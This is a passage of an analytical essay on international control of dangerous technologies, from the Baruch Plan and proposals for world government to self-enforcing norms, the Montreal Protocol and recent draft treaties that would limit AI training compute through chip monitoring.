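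Each government was asking the other to take the larger risk first. Explaining the Soviet side, Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said the Soviet Union had two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game, while the United States kept a stockpile of bombs, working factories and bomber bases. *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. The Soviet proposal was no fairer, since it would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who draw the lesson that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead.

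A better timetable might not have solved the problem of inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any survey thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. American planners had great difficulty finding Soviet targets, and inspectors would have found them. Openness might also have weakened Stalin's hold on power.

The Soviet government also doubted that the Authority would be neutral. The United States and its allies had a majority in the United Nations, and the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling body to be "in reality, probably… American".

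Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all made versions of the argument that it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had cast a veto, and short of war there was little they could do to it. This seems right about the most serious violations. It also exposes a weakness in the scheme, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant going to war with it. The veto still had some value to Moscow in smaller disputes, where a Western majority could otherwise have declared the Soviet Union a criminal state and authorised sanctions.

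At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a LessWrong post, the United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

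### Whether either side meant to agree

Historians have little doubt that the consultants were sincere, but they disagree about Baruch. One view is that he wanted a real agreement, but only on terms that required the United States to give up very little. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that he designed an obvious propaganda ploy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* (1972) presents the plan instead as "an early, serious attempt" at control. Each reading may be accurate for different months. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost any hope of agreement and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure.

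The evidence on the Soviet side also points to insincerity, although it is thinner. The historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. A few weeks later Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Holloway doubts that Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable, although the proposal taken alone looks like a real concession. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

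Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, or two powers with roughly equal forces. If they are right, the plan's failure is weaker evidence than it might seem about whether an atomic authority could have worked, because no government tried to run one and a better-designed proposal would probably have been rejected too.

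### World government or catastrophe

The consultants took three premises from a declaration that the American, British and Canadian leaders issued in November 1945: atomic weapons were more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate military defence against them, and no nation could keep a monopoly on them. Together these premises implied an arms race that states acting separately would find hard to stop. The declaration added that only preventing war itself would give complete protection.

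Some thinkers went further than the consultants and concluded that the world needed a single government. Jebari and Adler describe these "nuclear one-worlders". Several were realists, theorists who explain states' behavior by their need for security in a world with no higher authority. Realists had usually dismissed world government as fantasy, but the bomb gave them a reason to reconsider because it would let even a small state destroy a large one. If no state could protect its people by its own strength any longer, each had more to gain by submitting to a common power.

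The political theorist James Burnham (1947) argued in *The Struggle for the World* that either civilisation would be destroyed or a world empire would hold an absolute monopoly on atomic weapons. Bertrand Russell reasoned similarly. Trainer (2005) points out in *Solitary, Poor, Nasty, Brutish and Short* that Russell disliked Thomas Hobbes's philosophy but gave states the same advice Hobbes had given individuals, which was to accept a sovereign in order to escape a war of all against all.

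In a 1950 essay, Russell predicted that one of three things would happen before the end of the century unless something unforeseeable occurred. The German version, *Der Weg zum Weltstaat* ("The Road to the World State"), lists them as the end of humanity, a return to barbarism by a few survivors, and a single world government with a monopoly on the most important weapons.

The same reasoning could justify coercion. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Russell's support for threatening war was conditional, according to *Russell and Preventive War*, an article that defends him against the charge that he simply wanted to drop another bomb. He hoped the threat would make the Soviet Union consent, but admitted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".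 It would have been a poor bluff, because the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and a war would probably have begun with a Soviet occupation of much of Europe.

None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by 2000. UnHerd lists ten explanations, some of them jokes. The best known is deterrence, since neither side could expect to gain from a war that would destroy both. Another is that nuclear weapons spread more slowly than feared, because a useful deterrent requires a whole arsenal and the means to deliver it, which most countries did not think worth the trouble. The least comforting is luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

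George Orwell partly foresaw deterrence. In *Future of Socialism* (1947), he considered the possibility that fear of the bomb would stop everybody from using it. He thought this would be the worst outcome, because two or three superstates would divide the world and crush liberty, safe from conquest and rebellion. He was right that fear would deter use of the bomb, but the Soviet Union still collapsed.

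It is hard to tell how much of the peace was due to luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 2% in every year after Russell wrote, the world would have had about a 36% chance of getting through fifty years without one, so the peace is only weak evidence that the danger was smaller. At 5% a year the chance would have been about 8%, so the peace does count against estimates that high. Russell's confidence that the existing order could not last looks mistaken, but his fear of it may have been reasonable.

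### Deudney's alternative

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons make a world of fully independent states too dangerous, but does not think a world state is the answer. As Jebari and Adler summarise his argument, a world state would give whoever controlled it control of the means of destruction. Deudney would instead demobilise these weapons, separate their parts, slow the process of using them, and divide the power to decide among several authorities that would all have to agree. States would continue to exist, but all of them, including the most powerful, would depend on this common system for their security.

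As a hypothetical example, one body might store the warheads, another the missiles, and a third the launch codes, each answering to different governments. If each body had an independent 1% chance of wrongly agreeing to a launch, the chance of all three agreeing would be one in a million. Under a single authority it would be 1%. Baruch wanted to stop any one power from blocking action because he feared that the world would be too slow to punish a violator, whereas Deudney wants many powers to be able to block action because he is more worried about the weapons being used.

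Each design is weak where the other is strong. Deudney intends his system to preserve deterrence, but three bodies that must all agree could be too slow to deter a country that had secretly built its own bomb. The bodies may also fail together, for instance if one government infiltrates all three or a false alarm convinces them all. Deudney's system would also face the same transition problem as Baruch's, since somebody has to hand over weapons before being sure others have.

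### Would the Authority have been a singleton?

Scientists and managers from many countries would have made the Authority's everyday decisions. Barnard and colleagues expected a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, to oversee them, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. So people would have stayed in charge, though it's less clear which people. The Soviet Union objected, essentially, that it would be Americans.

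The Authority would have power over uranium, thorium, dangerous plants and research on explosives, while states would keep control of their armies, taxes and borders. It would keep reviewing which activities were dangerous, and a discovery could bring new ones under its control, although the consultants wanted national governments or the United Nations to approve the larger changes. They also urged that the Authority take on only what security required.

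The Authority would have controlled atomic energy through ownership and licences, but relied on member states to punish violations. This is the main reason it would not have been a singleton. It would have had no force of its own to stop a great power, and the consultants planned for the possibility that one would defy it. The nations could presumably have amended its charter by agreement, but any country strong enough to seize the plants on its territory could have ended the arrangement without the others' consent.

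A monopoly over one technology would make its holder a singleton only if that technology could defeat everything else and nobody could take it away. The atomic bomb of 1946 could not defeat everything else. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had taken a hard line with the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb, but he turned to cooperation after finding that this monopoly gave him little help in negotiations. An Authority with thousands of hydrogen bombs, when everyone else had none, would have been much closer to a singleton, but it would still have had to store them in some country, which might have seized them.

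## A democratic world state

World federalism is the view that nations should transfer a defined list of powers to a world government and keep the rest, as the states of a federation do. World federalists wanted this government to have an army and the power to try individuals. The Baruch Plan's atomic authority would have had neither.

One of the most detailed federalist plans is *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (1948), by Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues. Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, and ten colleagues wrote it between November 1945 and July 1947. When the aviator Charles Lindbergh telephoned to ask what world government was, Hutchins told him to call back in about two years, according to Time. The draft came out in March 1948.

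### The Chicago draft

National governments would surrender their arms to a Federal Republic of the World, which would divide power with them roughly as follows.

| Matter | World government | Nations |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | Commands the federal forces and sets a ceiling on national militias | Keep militias below the ceiling |
| Disputes and borders | Judges disputes between states and has the final say on boundaries and new states | May not use violence against one another |
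| Money | Levies federal taxes, runs a world bank, issues currency | Tax and spend for their own purposes |
| Migration | Approves or rejects migration laws, issues federal passports | Write the laws |
| Pensions, sickness insurance, schools | Requires them, and helps states that cannot afford them | Run them |
| Everything not on the federal list | No power | Full power |

The draft would give the world government powers well beyond keeping the peace. It could regulate much of world trade and buy out any business that had become a transnational monopoly. Earth, water, air and energy would be the common property of humanity, a principle that could justify almost any economic law. Some of the draft has aged badly. For example, the world government would administer territories it considered "immature for self-government", so some people would start out as wards rather than citizens.

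Voters would choose the government indirectly:

1. They elect one delegate per million people to a Federal Convention, which meets for thirty days every three years. With today's population it would have about 8,000 members.
2. The delegates split into nine regional groups, which nominate candidates.
3. The whole Convention elects a President for a single six-year term and a Council of 99 for three years, with nine members from each region and eighteen from anywhere.
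4. The Council passes laws. To override a President's veto it needs a two-thirds vote and the support of the Grand Tribunal, the highest court.

The regional quotas would give India, with 1.4 billion people, the same nine reserved seats as the region around the United States. This protects small regions but makes votes unequal.

Federal law would bind individuals as well as states. Federal courts would sit in the member countries, and one bench of the Grand Tribunal would hear only disputes between the world government and citizens or their associations. Anybody could challenge a law as unconstitutional, perhaps with help from the Tribune of the People, an elected official who speaks for minorities. The Baruch Plan could have punished a great power only by war, but under the Chicago draft a court could try a minister who had ordered a bomb built in secret, without punishing the minister's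 country.

A world state can enforce its laws against a minister only if somebody can arrest the minister. Hutchins and colleagues proposed that the federal forces answer to a Chamber of Guardians, made up of the President and six members of the Council. No serving officer could be a Guardian, and no three of the seven could come from the same region. In an emergency, two-thirds of the Council and two-thirds of the Grand Tribunal could suspend freedom of speech, assembly and travel for six months at the Guardians' request, and could renew the suspension without limit. A Guardian would lose office if most of the Chamber expected a rebellion in the Guardian's home region, unless all the other Guardians objected. A region close to revolt could therefore lose its say in military decisions when it most needed one.

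### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

No government adopted the draft, and interest in such plans faded during the Cold War. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described the subject as returning to mainstream scholarship. The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the most ambitious contribution, arguing that a world state would come whether or not anyone set out to build one.

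In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. Today's countries could keep control of culture, the economy and local politics. They could even keep their armies, provided that these fought only with common authority. Wendt's world state would therefore have much narrower powers than the Chicago republic.

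Half of the argument is about weapons. Rivals copy whatever new weapons work, so arms races make wars between equals more and more destructive. Wendt doesn't think this is enough to produce a world state. Nuclear deterrence can make a divided world tolerable, and frightened states may not trust one another enough to create a common government even if all would gain from it.

The other half comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and groups want recognition, which means that others accept them as having a standing of their own and owe them reasons before harming them. One-sided recognition is unstable. A slave will fight for recognition when there is a chance of getting it, and holding the slave down takes a lot of effort. The master also gets little satisfaction from the esteem of someone he considers worthless. Mutual recognition lasts longer, and Wendt thinks it gradually creates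 a shared identity. The argument has five stages when applied to states.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since all are enemies | Conquered peoples revolt, and equals wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited wars continue | Wars become costlier, and people resist dying in them when their nation's survival is not at stake |
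| World society | Peaceful settlement of disputes | A rogue state may attack, and nobody has a duty to help the victim |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can withdraw and rearm, so everyone's safety depends on the goodwill of others |
| World state | A common authority that can enforce these duties | Wendt expects it to last, barring shocks from outside |

States may skip stages or slip back to earlier ones. Wendt argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world in the 1940s, their subjects would either have broken up the empire or eventually have won equal recognition within it.

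The step from collective security to a world state is the hardest to explain, because the great powers would have the most to lose. Wendt expects destructive weapons to spread to weaker states and groups, and smaller states to unite into new great powers, until the existing great powers no longer benefit from staying out. His later talk *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015) adds a moral argument. People who believe in democracy think that those who hold power should be accountable to the people they affect, yet the Iraqis killed in the American invasion had no say in it. Citizens of a democratic great power would eventually find this hard to accept.

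Wendt guesses, with a question mark, that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, but the argument does not depend on this figure. As evidence of a trend, Wendt cites an estimate that the number of independent political units has fallen from 600,000 several thousand years ago to fewer than 200. Wendt calls a world state "inevitable" but allows for exceptions such as an asteroid impact or a plague.

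In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005), Shannon objects that Wendt both relies on human agency and neglects it. Wendt was a founder of constructivism, the view that the character of world politics depends on what states make of it. If states can choose how to see one another, they can presumably go on choosing not to merge. Wendt had already answered in the 2003 article that people's choices affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it forms.

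Another reply, in E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, is that political institutions are path dependent, so theories that give history a fixed destination are a poor way to study them. An early and perhaps accidental choice can make later changes so difficult that a system settles into a form nobody would have predicted. Wendt accepts that today's states are stable in this way for now. It is not clear why a world of two or three nuclear superstates, which Orwell feared, could not be stable in the same way. Wendt says only that it doesn't seem very plausible that consolidation would stop at two.

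These objections seem right about the word "inevitable". Wendt treats every move away from a world state as temporary and every move towards one as progress that will eventually hold, which is what the theory has to establish. This also makes the theory hard to test. In 2015 Wendt expected the European Union to integrate further, including in defence, and called attempts to conquer other states completely illegitimate. Britain voted to leave the Union a year later, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Neither event refutes the theory, because it allows setbacks of any length. The theory plausibly describes some pressures towards a world state, but it gives no measure of how strong they are.

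### Despotic or fragile

Immanuel Kant made the best-known objection to world government in 1795. In a passage quoted in *What's Wrong With a World State* (Burns, 2015), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He preferred a federation of independent states. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) lists John Rawls among the later philosophers who took up this warning. Rawls thought that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire whose regions repeatedly fought for their freedom.

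The two failures, despotism and breakup, are connected because a world government cannot count on willing obedience from distant peoples who share little with it or with each other. If it relies on force, it becomes despotic, and if it doesn't, regions may break away. Each attempt to leave also gives it a reason to use more force.

Federalists reply that most of the danger comes from centralisation, which a federation can avoid. If nations keep control of language, religion, schools and most taxes, people have less to rebel against. Wendt adds that states would join voluntarily and would insist on checks first. Wendt also cites India, which has long been a democracy and has more than a billion people and hundreds of languages. Finally, Wendt argues that a world in which each state may decide alone to kill foreigners is already a kind of despotism for those foreigners.

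India is good evidence that size and diversity don't rule out democracy. It is weaker evidence that a world state could be democratic, because India had a common independence movement and has neighbours to unite against. The Indian government also suspended civil liberties from 1975 to 1977, under emergency powers similar to those in the Chicago draft, although voters then voted it out.

Federalism cannot remove the dangers of both tyranny and secession, because somebody has to hold the weapons. In the Chicago republic the centre holds nearly all of them, so regions could neither break away easily nor resist a tyrant. If national armies survive, as Wendt allows, it would be much harder for a tyrant to control the members, but also for a legitimate world government to stop a well-armed member from leaving.

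Burns, a political scientist who debated Wendt at Hiram College, thinks the loss would go beyond politics. In Burns's view, people learn courage, honesty and the habits of self-government from particular national traditions, which a world state would have to weaken to keep the peace between nations. Burns cites the European Union as an example of officials regulating daily life at the expense of self-rule. Wendt argues that a world state could be stable only if it embraced national differences. The Chicago draft supports Wendt, at least on paper, since it requires six years of primary schooling but lets each country decide what children learn. Burns also regrets that a world state would offer no more occasions like Britain's stand in 1940, but that is a poor reason to keep such wars possible.

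### Nowhere to go, and too much to know

An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, opposes world government out of support for free migration rather than nationalism. People under bad governments have often been able to leave. The essay calls this "foot voting" and rates it above the ballot in some respects, because one vote almost never decides an election, while a person who emigrates does get a different government. Under a world government, nobody could emigrate, states would no longer compete for workers and businesses, and there would be no freer society abroad to serve as an example.

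The essay concedes one part of the reply, that a world government might remove barriers between countries. Today's states stop most would-be migrants at the border. The Chicago draft prohibits any law that restricts freedom of travel, so people could escape a bad national government more easily than they can now. A federation would also leave countries free to compete on everything outside the federal list. But none of this helps if the world government itself is bad, and it could suspend freedom of travel in an emergency. The exit objection is therefore a good reason to keep the federal list short.

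One objection to a democratic world state is that its voters would know too little about policy. One vote makes almost no difference, so most people sensibly spend little time studying policy, and many Americans cannot name the three branches of their own government. A world government would be larger and more complicated, and its voters would have to judge problems on continents they knew nothing about.

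Voters in a world state would have hardly less motive to learn than they do now, since a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an election already gives them no reason to study policy. But the subject would be harder. The Chicago system reduces this difficulty by asking voters only to choose a local delegate, who then helps choose the Council and the President, but this also makes it harder for voters to punish a bad President. Under the current system, national governments also make decisions about trade, war and emissions that affect foreigners, who have no vote in those countries and about whom the voters know just as little.

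Ignorance would matter most if it helped a demagogue take power, which in the worst case could lead to permanent totalitarian rule. The essay assumes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and puts the risk over a century at 37%. But 37% is the chance of avoiding dictatorship, and the risk is about 63%. The 1% is only an assumption, but the essay gives a reason to fear that the true figure might be higher, since much of the world's population has little or no experience of stable democracy.

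### What the public thinks

Supporters and opponents of world government have both tended to assume that most people reject it. Ghassim and Pauli tested this between 2018 and 2021 with online surveys of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together hold 54% of the world's population. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of the proposal and answered on a six-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support" with no neutral option.

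The basic version did not specify the kind of world government. The democratic version included representation through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third version gave the government "the right and the power to deal with global issues" such as climate change, poverty and peace, and left other issues to national governments. Other versions combined the democratic and global-issues descriptions or used the coronavirus pandemic as the example.

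| Version | Support, all countries counting equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues, with COVID-19 as the example | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, with COVID-19 as the example | 72% | 74% |

Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the wording very probably caused the differences. With all countries weighted equally, either description alone raised support by nearly 20 points, and adding the second made little further difference. Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries opposed a world government when neither description was given. A majority in every country except the United States supported a democratic world government limited to global issues, from 56% in Russia to about 80% in the most favourable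 countries, which included Egypt, India and Kenya. In the United States, 55% opposed that version and 70% opposed the one with neither description.

Support tended to be higher in populous countries and lower in rich, free and powerful ones. It is hard to tell which of these traits matters, because the data cover only 17 countries and wealth, freedom and power often go together. But the pattern is awkward for federalists, because a world state needs the consent of powerful countries most of all.

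It is unclear how well these answers predict support in a real campaign. The questions mentioned no costs, and none asked whether people would accept giving up their country's armed forces, which is central to the Chicago plan. Almost a third of the Americans in the sample skipped the question, compared with about 1% or fewer in most countries. People may also see little need for change. In a companion survey, *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found that most people do not see today's global governance as highly undemocratic.

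Some evidence suggests that such support is sincere. *Public International Redistribution in High Income Countries* (2025) describes experiments in the United States and four Western European countries on a global climate scheme that would cost those countries money. The researchers found no sign that participants overstated their support to look good. However, the scheme would not have required any country to give up its army. Many people outside the United States seem open to a limited, democratic world government, but nobody yet knows how many would still favour one after hearing a year of arguments against it.

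### Who would be in control

In the Chicago republic, voters would have the final say on matters ranging from disarmament to monopolies, and federal forces would enforce the courts' rulings. The republic would be a singleton if those forces could defeat any combination of militias, whereas a world state that relied on national armies might not be one.

Changing the arrangement would be slow. Two-thirds of the Council and of the Grand Tribunal would have to recommend an amendment, and two-thirds of the Convention would have to approve it at a session held every nine years. No member could leave, because the draft makes the republic "indivisible and one".

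Removing a bad President early would be harder still. It would take three-quarters of the Council and three-quarters of the Grand Tribunal, so 16 of the 60 justices could block it. Twelve justices leave office every three years and the President appoints their replacements, normally 24 in one term, so those appointees alone could keep a President in office. The ban on a second term would probably be a better protection against a bad President.

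Human disempowerment is a *collective* loss of control, so it can happen even when a human is in charge. In a world dictatorship, only one person or a small group could change course, and everybody else would have to hope that they did. In a democratic world state, billions of people and their descendants could replace their rulers, repeal laws that turned out badly and rewrite the constitution.

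This control would belong to humanity as a whole, not to each nation. Hungary's ten million people would elect about 10 of the 8,000 delegates, and could lose vote after vote with no right to secede. Unlike a dictator's subjects, they could still argue their case and look for allies before the next election. The emergency clause is again the weak point, because it allows the government to suspend free speech and the "privileges of citizenship", which may include voting. Humanity would keep control only as long as the Guardians and their troops accepted votes that went against them.

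## Global rules enforced without a world government

The Chicago draft relied on federal forces to enforce world law. Bostrom describes a moral code that would need no army, because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, which gives outsiders a reason to join. If this could work among states, the world might get binding global rules without having to trust anyone with the power to rule it.

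### When joining pays

Suppose that a fraction *x* of the world's states follow the code. They do each other favours, such as cheap loans, open trade and help in a crisis. These would be worth *b* a year to a state that received them from the whole world, and following the code costs *c* a year. An outsider gains by joining when

*xb* > *c*, or equivalently *x* > *c*/*b*.

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 3, a state gains by joining once 30% of states have joined. Until then, members would do better to leave, so the founders need another motive, such as conviction. Past that level, each new member makes membership more valuable to the rest, and the code can spread to every state.

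This leaves out cheats, who collect the favours while secretly breaking the code. A self-interested state will comply only if

*q* × *F* > *g*,

where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from cheating. Here the penalty is the loss of the favours, *xb*, and the gain is the cost saved, *c*. If followers catch half of all cheats, honesty pays only when more than 60% of states belong. If they catch a quarter, the threshold is 120%, which means that cheating pays even when every other state is honest.

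The formula also treats all states as equally dependent on favours. A very large country with its own food, energy and factories might need few, so the code would be least able to restrain the states that could do the most damage.

### Who punishes those who fail to punish

Withholding favours also hurts the country that does it. A country that stops trading with a cheat loses the trade, so although it wants the cheat punished, it would rather others did it. Galan and Izquierdo (2005) explain in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* that this is a second dilemma on top of the first.

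The political scientist Robert Axelrod explored the problem in 1986 with a computer simulation of 20 players. Each player in turn gets a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. The others may see the defection, and any who do can punish it. The punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. Players differ in boldness (how readily they defect) and vengefulness (how readily they punish). After every four rounds, the most successful strategies spread, the least successful disappear, and a few change at random.

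Occasional punishment can deter defection in this game. If each of the 19 other players has an even chance of seeing a defection, and punishes one in seven of those they see, the defector expects to lose about 12 points for a gain of 3. But the punisher loses 2 points and gains nothing, so players who leave punishment to others do better. Vengefulness therefore declines, and boldness eventually rises. Axelrod's five runs, of 100 generations each, gave mixed results, but he concluded that the norm would usually collapse, and later work confirmed this.

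Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. A player who sees a defection and ignores it now risks punishment from each of 18 others, losing 9 points each time. With the same probabilities as before, a player who ignores the defection loses between 11 and 12 points on average, while one who punishes it loses 2. Axelrod found that metanorms could prevent defection if the starting conditions were favourable enough.

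This held only for a while. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt the model and ran it for far longer than was possible in 1986. In the long run the starting conditions made no difference, and with Axelrod's own numbers the metanorm failed to prevent defection most of the time. Small changes to the parameters could also reverse the result. Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported the original findings. The two don't necessarily conflict, since Galan and Izquierdo agree that Axelrod was right about the short term. The reruns suggest that a norm can look secure for a long time and still break down, though twenty simulated players are a poor model of two hundred unequal states.

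Governments sometimes apply a metanorm through secondary sanctions. The United States has penalised foreign banks for dealing with Iran, including banks from countries that had no similar dispute with Iran. The threat works mainly because international banks need access to dollars. Because one powerful state does most of the punishing, this arrangement falls short of a self-enforcing code.

A different worry is that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms everyone. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study the evolution of culture, found this in 1992 when they modelled groups whose members punish anyone who breaks a rule, anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker, and anyone who fails to punish *that* person. Once such habits are common, somebody who breaks the rule avoids the burden of following it but is punished. The rule persists if the punishment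 is worse than the burden, whether the rule helps or harms the group.

A universal moral code could preserve a bad rule, as social pressure may have preserved duelling. A gentleman who refused a challenge could lose his standing, and friends who stood by him might risk theirs, so men who thought the custom foolish still fought. A universal rule would be harder to escape than duelling was, because there would be no foreign country where people lived differently.

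### The Montreal Protocol

The closest thing states have to such a code is probably the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, and no police force enforces it.

Its designers gave countries reasons to join. Members may not trade the chemicals, or some products that contain them, such as refrigerators, with countries outside the treaty, so each country that joined shrank the market open to the rest. Richer members also contribute to a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes, and it has received more than $4 billion since 1991. Poorer members also had about ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the fund. In the formula above, the trade measures raised *b* and the fund lowered *c*.

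The members have also dealt with open failures to comply. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they restricted its exports of the chemicals and arranged foreign money to help close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Secret violations are harder to handle. The best-known case involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to end production for such purposes by 2010.

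In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11 in the air had been falling about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, although countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making the chemical illegally. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11.

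Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) found supporting evidence in measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which sometimes receive air from China. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The source of the rest is uncertain, partly because, for many other regions, few stations could detect emissions.

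The emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that the global total dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, close to its level before the rise. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated eastern China's emissions at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 below the 2014–2017 average. They suggested that prompt reporting, followed by action from Chinese industry and government, may have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

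This case is encouraging because scientists detected the violation from outside the country, and publicity seems to have been enough to end it. But the first report was published more than five years after the rise began. The Chinese authorities were enforcing the rule against small firms that wanted a cheaper ingredient, and the state had little reason to protect them. A government that was cheating for its own military advantage would be much less likely to stop because scientists had published evidence of it.

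### A draft treaty to postpone superintelligence

The first of two recent proposals would apply similar methods to a technology that governments value far more than foam. In *Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence**, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team offers

 a full draft treaty. It would postpone superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The main restriction is on the amount of computation that goes into training a model.

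| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval, monitoring and pre-approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ | Complete ban |

People could keep using existing AI, but new models would have to be trained with less computation than some from 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

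Inspectors would check compliance with these limits by tracking chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives three reasons for this approach: advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips, large clusters are relatively easy to find, and a government can withhold a physical object more easily than it can stop people copying data or algorithms. Chips would therefore be a bottleneck, as uranium was in the Baruch Plan. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster small enough to escape monitoring could not break the upper limit quickly.

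Limits on computation would become less effective over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring its training. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes verification harder. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would watch them through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, which is far more intrusive than anything in the Montreal Protocol.

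An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement with help from a technical body. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They want nearly every state to join, and only members could own AI chips that, if unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Like the Montreal trade measures, this rule would penalize states that stay out.

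A defector would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could disrupt its project by other means. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher includes destroying infrastructure among the options. Accusers would not have to prove what the defector intended, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. The council has no forces of its own, so if China or the United States defected, the other would have to decide whether to risk a war.

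Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. They also warn that technical progress could make the treaty less effective, because it mainly controls the training of models. Once a model can do much of AI research by itself, governments would also have to control how people use it.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slower route to superintelligence instead of an indefinite halt. It presents this strategy, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI improves until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s. Development then pauses at that level while researchers, with AI's help, work on making more powerful systems safe.

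The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project. The chips would then go to data centres that the other side could inspect. AI companies would also have to publish their research. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, said they should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

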